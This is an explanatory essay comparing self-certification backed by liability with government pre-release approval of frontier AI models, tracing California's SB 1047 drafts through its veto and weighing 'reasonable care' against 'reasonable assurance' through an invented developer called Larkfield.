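# Self-certification backed by liability as a substitute for pre-release approval of AI models

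## What self-certification is and how it differs from government approval

Under self-certification, a company that has trained a powerful AI model decides for itself whether the model is safe enough to release. It tests the model against a standard written into law, records its conclusion (the safety determination), and releases the model on that basis. The government can penalize the company afterwards if the determination was careless or false, and people whom the model harms may be able to sue. Under pre-release approval, also called licensing, the developer may not release the model until a public authority approves it.

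American lawmakers are debating both self-certification and government approval. An early text of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, would have let developers decide for themselves whether they could make a "positive safety determination", but the governor vetoed the final bill. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that rely on transparency, incident reports and safety frameworks (developers' written plans for assessing and reducing severe risks). Congress had passed no AI law of its own by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support in both parties for mandatory risk frameworks,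 but calls the scope and timing of any federal law uncertain under divided government.

### Models, compute and weights

These laws target frontier models, which are highly capable general-purpose AI models that can write software, answer questions about chemistry and carry out long tasks on a computer. Capability is hard to measure, so lawmakers usually use the amount of computation that went into training instead. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law California enacted in September 2025, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, or a hundred million billion billion. The total includes later fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model.

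Training compute is a rough proxy for danger, but developers can estimate it before training begins. California requires its Department of Technology to review the definition every year, considering whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. SB 1047 had also included a $100 million cost test. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) explains that, as computing got cheaper, a fixed FLOP threshold alone would eventually have covered smaller companies.

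A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. In a hosted release, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests, so it can watch for misuse, cut off a user or withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights and cannot take them back. Anyone can then copy and modify them, and anyone with enough hardware can run the model. Users may also be able to remove its safeguards; Brookings reported in 2024 that a determined person could strip them from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

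The example from here on is an invented developer called Larkfield, which has an annual turnover of $10 billion and assets of $50 billion. It has trained a model with 2×10^26 FLOP, at a compute cost of $1 billion, and plans to publish the weights. Its training compute is twice California's threshold, and its revenue is twenty times the $500 million above which the state treats a company as a "large" frontier developer, with heavier duties. Larkfield could not plausibly claim that it didn't know the rules applied.

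### Liability, penalties and injunctions

Suppose Larkfield publishes the model and a stranger uses it to break into a hospital network. Whether the hospital can recover its losses depends on tort liability, the duty to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed. Shavell (2005) distinguishes two basic rules in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of accident law. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the courts require, which lawyers call due care or reasonable care. Negligence is the usual rule. Courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives, Shavell's example.

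Once the hospital has shown that Larkfield's model caused the break-in, which may itself be hard, a court applying strict liability needs only to determine the size of the loss. A court applying negligence must also decide how much testing a reasonable developer would have done before publishing the model, then find out how much Larkfield did. Shavell points out that the negligence standard cannot include a precaution the court cannot observe. A legal duty to document safety tests therefore matters even in a private lawsuit, because the judge can use those records to assess the developer's testing.

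Public authorities have two further tools, civil penalties and injunctions. A civil penalty is a sum that a company pays to the state for breaking a statute, whether or not anyone came to harm. Under SB 53 it can reach $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and a court can issue one before any harm occurs. According to CNA, which relies on press reports, a draft federal bill from the AI company Anthropic would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to suspend a model that poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, by one of a few listed routes such as a cyberattack. Such an order would stop Larkfield's release if it came before publication. After publication, it could take down Larkfield's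 own download page but would not affect copies that others had already downloaded.

### Three ways to control a release

Governments can combine these tools in many ways, but most proposals are variations on the three regimes below.

| | Government approval | Self-certification with later penalties | Ordinary liability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on release | A public authority | The developer, under a standard set by law | The developer, with no release standard beyond the general duty of care |
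| When an outsider first judges the decision | Before release | Usually after release, whether or not harm has occurred | After harm, if a victim sues |
| On what evidence | Tests that the authority requires and examines | The developer's own tests and its written determination | Whatever the parties can obtain for the trial |
| Who bears the cost of a wrong "yes" | Victims, and the developer if they can still sue it | Victims; the developer through penalties, plus damages where the law allows suits | Victims, unless they win and the developer can pay |
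| Who bears the cost of a wrong "no" | The developer and its would-be users | The developer, by its own choice, and its would-be users | The developer, by its own choice, and its would-be users |

The model for government approval is usually the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new drug may go on sale. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation more narrowly than political debate tends to, as a system in which the regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking the next step and uses the results to decide whether it may take that step. A drug company runs its trials in phases, which the FDA follows on roughly the same schedule as the company, and then submits a large dossier on which the FDA bases its decision. The company tests more because the regulator probably demands stronger evidence than the company would demand of itself.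 It also wants to maintain a good reputation with the regulator because its future drugs will need approval too. On this account, most of the cost comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision.

Two members of the House, one from each party, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require a developer to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government failed to finish on time, the developer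 could release the model anyway, so Larkfield would wait at most two months for an answer if the bill covered it. This makes the bill less strict than the FDA's veto, but it would still be a large change from current federal policy. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 sets up voluntary government access to new models and states that it does not authorise licensing.

Under self-certification, a developer must still test its model but doesn't need the government's permission to release it. Larkfield would run its evaluations, compare the results with the legal standard and sign the determination, and it could publish the weights that afternoon. Carpenter and Ezell note that many existing rules already require testing, audits or disclosure without making them a condition of approval. Self-certification differs from ordinary liability mainly in when someone checks compliance. Shavell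 (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, observes that authorities ordinarily assess compliance with regulation whether or not harm has occurred, while courts assess negligence only after harm has occurred. An attorney general could therefore pursue Larkfield over a false safety record for a model that had never hurt anybody. But someone has to look for such violations, whereas courts applying negligence examine only cases in which harm occurred, which costs less and, on Shavell's analysis, should let them examine each case in more detail.

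Where no frontier law applies, roughly all that remains is ordinary liability. Brookings points out that tort law already binds AI developers to a duty of reasonable care, and that SB 1047 would largely have spelled out what the duty meant for them. With no statute, Larkfield could publish without writing anything down, and the hospital would have to reconstruct afterwards what the company knew. Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that claimants in AI cases start at a systematic disadvantage because the systems are opaque and responsibility is spread along a chain of companies. Adopting one regime does not by itself rule out the others. Carpenter and Ezell stress that approval coexists with liability in many regulated industries.

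### The case for letting the developer decide

The developer knows the most about the model. Larkfield's engineers chose the training data, watched the model's abilities appear and can run any experiment they like on it, whereas an official arriving at the end sees a finished product and a stack of documents. Economists have long treated this gap as a reason to prefer liability. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four things that should settle the choice between liability and regulation, and the difference in knowledge between the authority and private parties comes first. (The others are whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.)

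The gap may be wider for AI than for drugs. Drug regulators know where to look for harm. The liver, for instance, breaks down many medicines, and researchers have established ways to measure damage to it. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI offers anything comparable, since it is hard even to define the regulated product, and the list of possible harms is open-ended. Developers face this problem too. Tran claims that even sophisticated advance assessment cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only in real use, and this applies to Larkfield's tests as much as to a government's. The government also holds some of the relevant knowledge. Josh Gottheimer, the Democratic sponsor of the American AI Security Act, says that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. A developer judging whether its model would help a weapons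 programme may face the same limits.

An approval office needs people who can test a frontier model competently, and the AI companies are trying to hire the same people. If the office can't hire enough of them, applications either wait or get a cursory review. The American AI Security Act's provision for missed deadlines at least allows for the possibility of delay. Self-certification leaves the testing to the companies, where the specialists already work. Brookings saw a similar merit in SB 1047, under which developers would have designed the details of their own safety protocols.

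The most common complaint about government approval is delay. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, accepts that worries about the hacking abilities of recent models are legitimate but still regards compulsory approval as the wrong response. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries less about honest delay than about abuse. It expects an AI regulator to fall under the industry's influence or to punish companies that the government of the day dislikes, which is a particular danger with a product that generates speech. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), which favours restricting dangerous models, examines the risk that American developers would challenge an approval scheme under the First Amendment, among other grounds. Under self-certification, developers do not have to wait for approval and officials cannot withhold it, although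 a determined government may find other ways to put pressure on companies.

### The worry about letting the developer decide

Larkfield has spent $1 billion on computing and earns none of it back unless it releases the model. The managers who must account for that money also sign the safety determination. This can go wrong even if everyone is honest, because test results on a new model are often ambiguous. A company with a launch date has a strong incentive to read an ambiguous result as a pass, skip the expensive follow-up experiment, or set a lenient threshold in the first place. If the model then does serious damage, most of it falls on people outside the company.

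*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that public institutions should govern AI, not "the self-judgment of a handful of business executives". It cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable, and argues that such commitments discourage any pause, even one the company's own safety researchers might recommend. It adds that insurance, bonds and compensation funds assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards, and that this assumption fails in a catastrophe. It proposes licensing, with independent tests before deployment and a legal power to halt.

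Defenders of self-certification reply that penalties and lawsuits are meant to change what the managers want. If a wrong "yes" costs Larkfield enough, it will test as hard as a regulator would have made it test, and with better knowledge of where to look. This depends on the penalties and damages being large enough, and on someone catching the wrong "yes". Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that neither tool reduces risk to the right level by itself, because the regulator knows too little and the threat of liability weakens whenever a company might escape suit or be unable to pay in full. Using the two together is generally better in his model. Self-certification with penalties is one way to combine them, but the government acts late, and when a company is about to publish its model's weights, that may be after the last chance to stop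 it.

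## How the early SB 1047 drafts let developers certify their own models

SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, would have made developers judge a model's safety before the model existed. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and lawmakers amended it ten times before passing it at the end of August. The 20 March text contains the full certification procedure. A revision of 8 April, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), changed two definitions but not the procedure.

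### The decision before training

The March text applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations, plus any that developers could expect to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could make a positive safety determination. To do so, it had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, after allowing for a reasonable safety margin and possible later changes to the model. The text gave no number for the margin, or for how small a possibility had to be before a developer could exclude it.

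Nobody can test a model that hasn't been trained yet, so the drafters let developers compare it with another model. A developer could make the determination if the new model would score lower than a reference model on all the relevant benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and would have no greater general capability. The reference could be a model that was too small for the law to cover and "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities, or a covered model with a positive determination of its own. The first company to reach a new level of capability would therefore do the difficult testing, and companies behind it could rely on the result, including any mistakes in it. If Larkfield's closest rival had tested carelessly and certified its model as safe, Larkfield could have used that certificate to justify its own.

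The developer then had to send a certificate to the Frontier Model Division, an office that the bill would have created in the state's Department of Technology. The certificate had to state the basis for the developer's conclusion, under penalty of perjury. The Division could issue guidance, review annual reports and advise the Attorney General about possible violations, but it could not reject a developer's conclusion.

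An unreasonable determination did not protect a developer, however. A determination was unreasonable if it was wrong because the developer had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk or a weakness in its tests. A risk counted as foreseeable if, by the time of release, it had been identified by another developer of a comparable model, the federal AI Safety Institute, the Frontier Model Division, or a standards or testing body that either of those agencies cited. This gave developers a reason to follow each other's published results. Oddly, the list did not include risks that only the developer's own engineers had noticed, though a court might have counted those as foreseeable anyway because the text used "if" rather than "only if".

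### Hazardous capabilities and later fine-tuning

A model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to enable any of the following harms, and if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones
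- at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts autonomously in ways that would break California's Penal Code if a human did the same
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The comparison was with a world that had no covered models. Suppose Larkfield's model could help someone attack a power grid, and three competing models could help just as much. Larkfield could not have argued that its model made no difference, because the attack would be harder if none of the four existed. Otherwise, each of the four developers could have made that argument by citing the other three models.

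The definition also included capabilities that would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to demonstrate them. Modification covered further training, giving the model new tools or data, combining it with other software, and removing its safeguards. A model that refused every question about nerve agents could still have a hazardous capability if an expert could remove the refusals and get useful answers.

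This rule formally treated hosted and open-weight models alike, since the determination concerned what a model could do, regardless of who held the weights. But if a developer could not make the determination, a hosted model could still be released behind safeguards, such as refusing to let customers fine-tune it on dangerous material, while a company that published the weights did not have that option. A positive determination was therefore close to the only practical way for an open-weight developer to release a model, and the fine-tuning rule made that determination harder to reach.

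The March text also counted any modified copy of a model as a "derivative", however much training the modifier added, and the original developer had to account for what derivatives might do. Someone could have trained Larkfield's weights further with ten times the computing power Larkfield had used, and the result would still have been a derivative of Larkfield's model. Brookings counts this among the bill's real problems and found it still there in the version of 16 May. Lawmakers fixed it in June by excluding from the definition any model fine-tuned with more than 25 per cent of the original computing power, which for Larkfield means 5×10^25 operations. The final bill used a fixed threshold instead, so that anyone who fine-tuned a model with more than 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became a developer with duties of their own.

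### Duties without a determination

A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train its model, unless an unreasonable risk remained that someone, or the model itself, would use its hazardous capabilities to cause one of the listed harms. Before training, the developer had to protect the weights against theft, including by sophisticated attackers, and build a way to shut the model down promptly. It also had to write a safety and security protocol, send a copy to the Frontier Model Division, and put a senior employee in charge of carrying it out. The protocol had to name the tests and the results that would justify a later positive determination, explain how the tests allowed for fine-tuning by outside experts, and give enough detail for a third party to repeat them.

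Once training had finished, the developer ran those tests. If the results let it reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, it could make the positive determination at that point and avoid most of the remaining duties. It had to send the Division a certification with its methods and results within 90 days, and no more than 30 days after release. Larkfield could therefore have published its weights on the first of the month and waited until the end of the month to explain why it had thought this was safe. A regulator reading the explanation would have learned about any gap in the tests only after other people had downloaded the model.

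If the tests did not support a determination, the developer could still release the model, but it first had to put in place reasonable safeguards to prevent people from using the hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm, or from building a derivative that did so. Before release, it also had to set reasonable requirements for those who modified the model and ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that investigators could trace the model's actions to the model and to the user responsible. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The developer made this judgment too, so the March text relied on its self-assessment of both what the model could do and whether the safeguards were enough. Every year a senior officer had to certify compliance, describe the model's hazardous capabilities and assess the chance that the protocol would fail.

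Supporters of open models particularly objected to the shutdown duty. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, describes it as a "kill switch". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, later argued that such a duty would end open-source AI because developers cannot control a model after releasing it. Brookings responds that earlier versions had unambiguously limited the duty to models under the developer's control. But the March text was less clear, because it defined a full shutdown as stopping every copy and derivative in the custody, control or possession of "a person", without saying which person. This most naturally means that each person shuts down what they hold, but it could be read differently. The version of 5 June named developers and operators of computing clusters,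 and it excluded models distributed under a standard licence that the recipient hadn't negotiated, which is how companies normally publish weights.

### Honest errors and weights already in circulation

Under the March text, a developer could make a good-faith error in its pre-training determination and still count as having complied with that step. To qualify, it had to report the error to the Frontier Model Division within 30 days of completing training and stop operating the model until it had met the duties that applied without a determination.

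This works for a hosted model. Suppose Larkfield predicts that its new model will be weaker than one already certified, finishes training, and finds on the tenth day that the model is much better at biology than expected. It reports the error, switches off its servers, writes the protocol it had skipped and starts again, and the public loses a few weeks of access.

Now suppose Larkfield had published the weights on the second day. The text would have allowed this, because a developer with a pre-training determination had no duty to repeat the capability tests after training. When Larkfield found the same problem on the tenth day, it could have stopped its own copies and removed the download page, but several thousand people might already have had the model. The bill did not define "ceases operation". If the phrase meant every copy everywhere, Larkfield could never have met the condition,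 and an open-weight developer would have lost the protection as soon as somebody downloaded the file. If it meant only Larkfield's copies, Larkfield would have complied even while the dangerous model continued to circulate. The second reading is more likely, since a court would probably have read the definition of a full shutdown the same way, but it would have done very little to protect anybody the model might harm.

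Even on that reading, Larkfield could resume operating the model only after complying with the ordinary duties, including protecting the weights from misuse and unsafe modification. It is hard to see how a company could protect weights it has already given away.

The deadline was also strict, because the 30 days ran from the end of training regardless of when the developer found its mistake. Independent researchers often discover capabilities months after a model's release. A developer that learned of its error from them would have missed the deadline and would have had to argue instead that its determination was reasonable at the time.

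### Would an honest mistake have been perjury?

The words "under penalty of perjury" caused more public argument than the rest of the procedure. In March, they applied to the certificate a developer filed before training. By 5 June, according to the official summary at the head of the bill, they also applied to the annual certificate.

Opponents warned that developers could go to prison for being wrong. In online notes on the bill, Lengerich quoted the definition of a positive safety determination and concluded that someone who got a prediction about the future wrong "might go to jail". *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the trade group Chamber of Progress, noted that perjury carries up to four years in prison in California. It suggested that a developer might face a perjury investigation even if a criminal wrote his own malicious code and used the developer's AI only for the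 accompanying email. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued more carefully that developers would have to certify the nature and magnitude of the harms their models might cause, when even leading researchers disagree about what those are.

Supporters replied that perjury requires a lie. Brookings quotes the California standard, under which the accused must have willfully stated as true something they knew was false. Wiener wrote that good-faith mistakes and incorrect predictions about a model's performance were not perjury. *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, a blog post by a doctor, compared the certificate to medical leave forms, which doctors sign under the same penalty without going to prison if their diagnosis turns out to be wrong.

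The supporters were right about the law. A developer whose forecast fails has not knowingly made a false statement, and a crime committed with a model does not make the developer's certificate false. The uncertainty that worried DeepLearning.AI would, if anything, have protected developers, since a prosecutor would have struggled to prove that an officer knew the answer to a question on which experts disagreed. But the certificates also contained plain facts, and officers could have been prosecuted for lying about those. Larkfield's chief technology officer, for example, would have been lying if she had certified that the tests found nothing while a report on her desk showed that the fine-tuned model had designed a working toxin.

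The harder case is an officer who signs after reading an email from an engineer who thinks the testers gave up too early. Hearing a doubt is different from knowing that the certificate is false, but a prosecutor might have tried to treat them as the same. Brookings reports a concern that an ambitious prosecutor could use the provision against companies, but also notes that perjury charges are rare and convictions rarer. A rule like this could have discouraged candid internal emails, which would be bad for a regime that depends on developers investigating their own models.

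The August amendments removed the criminal sanction. Calvin writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, prepared for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, that the revised bill created no new criminal liability. Certifications became "statements of compliance", subject to existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies. Brookings doubts that the change made much practical difference, because convictions are rare.

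### From determination to exemption to neither

Lawmakers had begun to change the determination itself much earlier. *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a copy of the 16 April text, renames the positive safety determination the "limited duty exemption" and replaces "require" with "authorize". A developer no longer had to decide before training whether its model qualified, and could instead accept the full set of duties. The new name was more accurate, because a positive determination had always exempted the developer from other obligations and had never been a permit to release the model.

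The California Legislature's text of 5 June kept the exemption and the good-faith error rule but changed the test. A developer now had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model lacked a hazardous capability; previously, it had to reasonably exclude one. The definition of hazardous capability also now counted a harm only if it would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model that failed to qualify for the exemption. A model was therefore no longer hazardous for giving help that an exempt model could provide equally well.

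Two weeks later, the Assembly's privacy committee removed the exemption in amendments proposed for a hearing on 18 June. The California Legislature's analysis presents these amendments as clarifying and strengthening the bill. Every developer of a covered model would now have to write a protocol before training and assess the model before release. This meant more paperwork for a company training a large model that was plainly weaker than several that others had tested, which the comparison rule had exempted. But the exemption had also given developers a good reason not to look too hard for problems, because those whose tests came back clean escaped the annual certifications and the release safeguards. Without it, a clean result brought fewer benefits, although a developer still needed one to justify publishing the weights.

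The committee's version also came closer to pre-release approval than any other. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited private auditor before using a covered model or making it available. According to the analysis, the bill created no "state-sponsored licensing regime". That was strictly true, because the auditor would have been a private firm, but the effect on a developer waiting for the certificate could have been similar. The bill that passed required an annual audit from 2026 but dropped the certificate, so no release depended on an auditor's approval.

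LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) records further amendments on 3 July and on 19 and 22 August. The August changes removed the proposed Frontier Model Division and sent the statements of compliance to the Attorney General instead. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Under that limit, a careless self-assessment that led to neither would no longer have brought a civil penalty. Brookings says that Anthropic asked for the limit on enforcement before harm and that it significantly reduced the bill's protective power. Other critics had wanted a stronger bill from the start. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, called it an important first step that fell short, and argued that developers should be strictly liable for the harm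 their models cause.

### Larkfield under the March text and the final text

Larkfield's model falls under both versions. In this example, it is more capable than any model with a positive determination, so Larkfield cannot use the comparison rule before training.

| | Text of 20 March 2024 | Text passed in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Decides that it cannot make a determination. Secures the weights, builds a shutdown capability, writes a protocol and sends it to the Frontier Model Division | Secures the weights, builds a shutdown capability for copies it controls, writes a protocol and publishes a redacted version |
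| After training | Tests whether it can reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, including after expert fine-tuning | Assesses whether the model is reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keeps records that let others repeat the tests |
| If the tests find nothing | Makes a positive determination, which ends most duties | Keeps all its duties |
| If the tests find a danger | May not release while an unreasonable risk remains | May not release while an unreasonable risk remains |
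| First filing after release | Certification with test methods and results, within 30 days, if it has made a determination | Statement of compliance, within 30 days, in every case |
| Later years | Annual certification only if it has no determination | Annual audit and annual statement of compliance |

If the tests find nothing, the final August text imposes more duties on Larkfield. Under the March draft, Larkfield would have published the weights, sent its certificate and then owed little more than periodic reviews and incident reports. The August text would also have required a yearly audit and a signed statement explaining what the signing officer had read and checked. These statements would have continued for as long as the model remained available. But the duty covered only derivatives that the developer controlled, and an unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so Larkfield could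 apparently have ended the statements by withdrawing its own copies, even with thousands still in use elsewhere.

Suppose the biologists Larkfield hires fine-tune the model until it gives real help with a pathogen. Under both texts, the decision depends on whether an unreasonable risk remains, and Larkfield is the first to judge that. The August text gave Larkfield somewhat more room to conclude that no such risk remained. Its definition of harm covered only harm that the model would cause or "materially enable", and it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Calvin's example of what the definition still covered was an expert synthesis of obscure virology papers that helps someone make and release a bioweapon. If Larkfield's model can do that, publishing the weights would be very hard to defend, because no safeguard Larkfield adds will constrain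 the people who download them. Larkfield could still offer the model from its own servers if it could make the safeguards there work.

The August bill no longer included the formal certificate of safety, but it remained a self-certification regime because no official or auditor had to agree before a model's release.

### The veto

The California Legislature passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly on 28 August and 30 to 9 in the Senate the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

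In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to the bill's scope. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he argued that smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous, so the law might give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about what AI systems can do.

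The first objection has some force, since training compute is only a rough proxy for danger. The second is weaker because the bill dealt with mass-casualty weapons and attacks on infrastructure, where the danger may come from what a model can do for anyone who has it, regardless of the setting its developer intended. Neither objection concerned developers assessing their own models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53, which followed a year later, as much narrower than SB 1047 and as using transparency to hold developers accountable.

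## Reasonable assurance and reasonable care

In August 2024 California's lawmakers replaced "reasonable assurance" in SB 1047 with "reasonable care". A court applying the new standard would judge how the developer behaved, whereas the old one would have had it judge how confident the developer was entitled to be that its model would not cause a disaster. A developer that behaves impeccably can still have poor grounds for confidence, and this can easily happen when it tests a new AI model.

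### Reasonable care in negligence law

The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from a case about a barge, the *Anna C*. In January 1944 it broke away from a New York pier with a load of flour, drifted into a tanker whose propeller pierced the barge's hull, and sank. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because its attendant had left the evening before. The court had to decide whether the owner had been careless in leaving the barge unattended. If so, the owner would recover less from the companies that had set it adrift.

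Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who fails to take a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

Hand offered the algebra tentatively and put no numbers into it. He held that in a crowded wartime harbour, where tugs were constantly moving barges, the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. He left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night.

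Suppose Larkfield is considering one more round of tests before it publishes its model. For $5 million, specialists would spend two months fine-tuning the model and trying to make it help with a pathogen. A disaster would cost $10 billion. No round of tests removes all the risk, so the value of the tests depends on how much they would lower the chance of a disaster. If they would lower it by one in a thousand, they are worth $10 million, and Larkfield should run them. If they would lower it by one in a hundred thousand, they are worth $100,000, and Larkfield may skip them. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, so a judge can use the formula to identify what to weigh, but not to decide a case like this.

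A developer also cannot establish reasonable care merely by showing that it did what other developers do. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the East Coast when a gale sank one barge from each tow. The tugs had missed an evening weather forecast because they had no working radio. Only one company on that coast equipped its tugs with radios, so the owner had followed the usual practice of the trade. In *The Tj Hooper*, Hand (1932) accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but he held the tugs liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

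Custom is still evidence, and it can count against a defendant. *Trimarco v. Klein*, a 1982 New York case reprinted in Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters*, concerned an injury from ordinary glass in a bathtub enclosure. The evidence against the building's owners included proof that shatterproof glass was becoming the industry standard.

### Reasonable assurance in audits and nuclear licensing

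Reasonable assurance is a term from professions whose members must vouch for a result. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of American listed companies. Under its *AS 1000*, an auditor must obtain reasonable assurance, meaning a high but not absolute level of confidence, about whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement due to error or fraud. The standard's Federal Register notice (2024) lists "due professional care" as a separate principle.

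An auditor can take reasonable care and still not have reasonable assurance. Suppose a fire has destroyed a company's sales records. The auditor interviews the staff, writes to the customers and does everything else a good auditor would do, but she still can't tell whether the revenue figure is right. Without reasonable assurance, she can't sign a clean opinion on the accounts.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, uses "reasonable assurance" in much the same way. In a notice about a change to a reactor's licence, the NRC (2009) reported that its staff had found reasonable assurance that the operator could carry out the licensed activities "without endangering the health and safety of the public".

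A dispute over the Oyster Creek plant shows what a finding of reasonable assurance can rest on. The operator, AmerGen, wanted to run the plant for an extended period, but nobody was sure how fast the steel shell around the reactor was corroding. An NRC licensing board (2007) had to decide whether AmerGen planned to measure the shell's thickness often enough. After a two-day hearing, the board found that the ultrasonic measurements, together with the rest of the plan for managing the ageing shell, gave reasonable assurance that the shell would keep its necessary safety margin. According to a later NRC document, one judge would also have required AmerGen to estimate the thickness of the steel between the measured points.

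The argument was about how thick the steel shell was and would remain, and AmerGen's diligence mattered only as evidence of that. Neither the board's finding nor the auditor's objective defines "reasonable" as a percentage.

### A careful developer without assurance

Suppose Larkfield pays for the extra round of tests. It hires biologists who have already tested three rival models, gives them the weights and all the computing power they ask for, and keeps full records. After two months they have not got the model to design a dangerous pathogen. But it improved steadily as they trained it and was still improving when time ran out. They report that they can't say whether a better-funded team would succeed.

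Larkfield has tested more thoroughly than any of its rivals, and a court that looked only at the testing would probably find that it had taken reasonable care. But like the auditor with the burnt records, Larkfield can't honestly claim reasonable assurance. Its own experts have said they don't know whether the model could help with a weapon.

The reverse can also happen, though it is less worrying. A company that trains a very large model on only weather data might skip most of the tests and still be justifiably confident that the model can't explain how to make nerve gas.

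Reasonable care may also extend to the decision to publish. Someone who had read the biologists' report might keep the model on the company's own servers for another six months, and a jury could find Larkfield careless for not doing so. Brookings thought a jury might find a lack of reasonable care in releasing a model with dangerous capabilities and no restrictions. This would bring the two standards closer together, but they would still differ. In a negligence case, Larkfield could argue that waiting would have sacrificed the large benefits of an open release for researchers and small companies. Those benefits may be real, but they are not evidence of what the model can do, so they can't make Larkfield any more confident that it is harmless.

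### The August 2024 amendment

SB 1047 still used the reasonable assurance standard in July 2024, when the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) summarised the bill for its clients. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for the June hearing, gives the full wording. The bill defined reasonable assurance only by saying that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that passed, contains the new wording. In both versions, "critical harm" broadly means the kinds of disaster listed in the March draft.

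| | Committee text, June 2024 | Bill as passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | Must provide reasonable assurance that the developer will not produce a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Must specify protections that would fulfil the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing such a model |
| Testing | Must name tests and results sufficient for reasonable assurance that the model poses no such risk | Must identify a testing procedure that takes reasonable care to evaluate whether the model poses such a risk |
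| Release | No release if there is an unreasonable risk that the model *can* cause or enable a critical harm | No release if there is an unreasonable risk that the model *will* cause or materially enable a critical harm |

The change is clearest in the row on testing. The June text required tests good enough to justify a conclusion. The August text instead required the developer to test carefully, and an inconclusive result did not by itself breach that duty.

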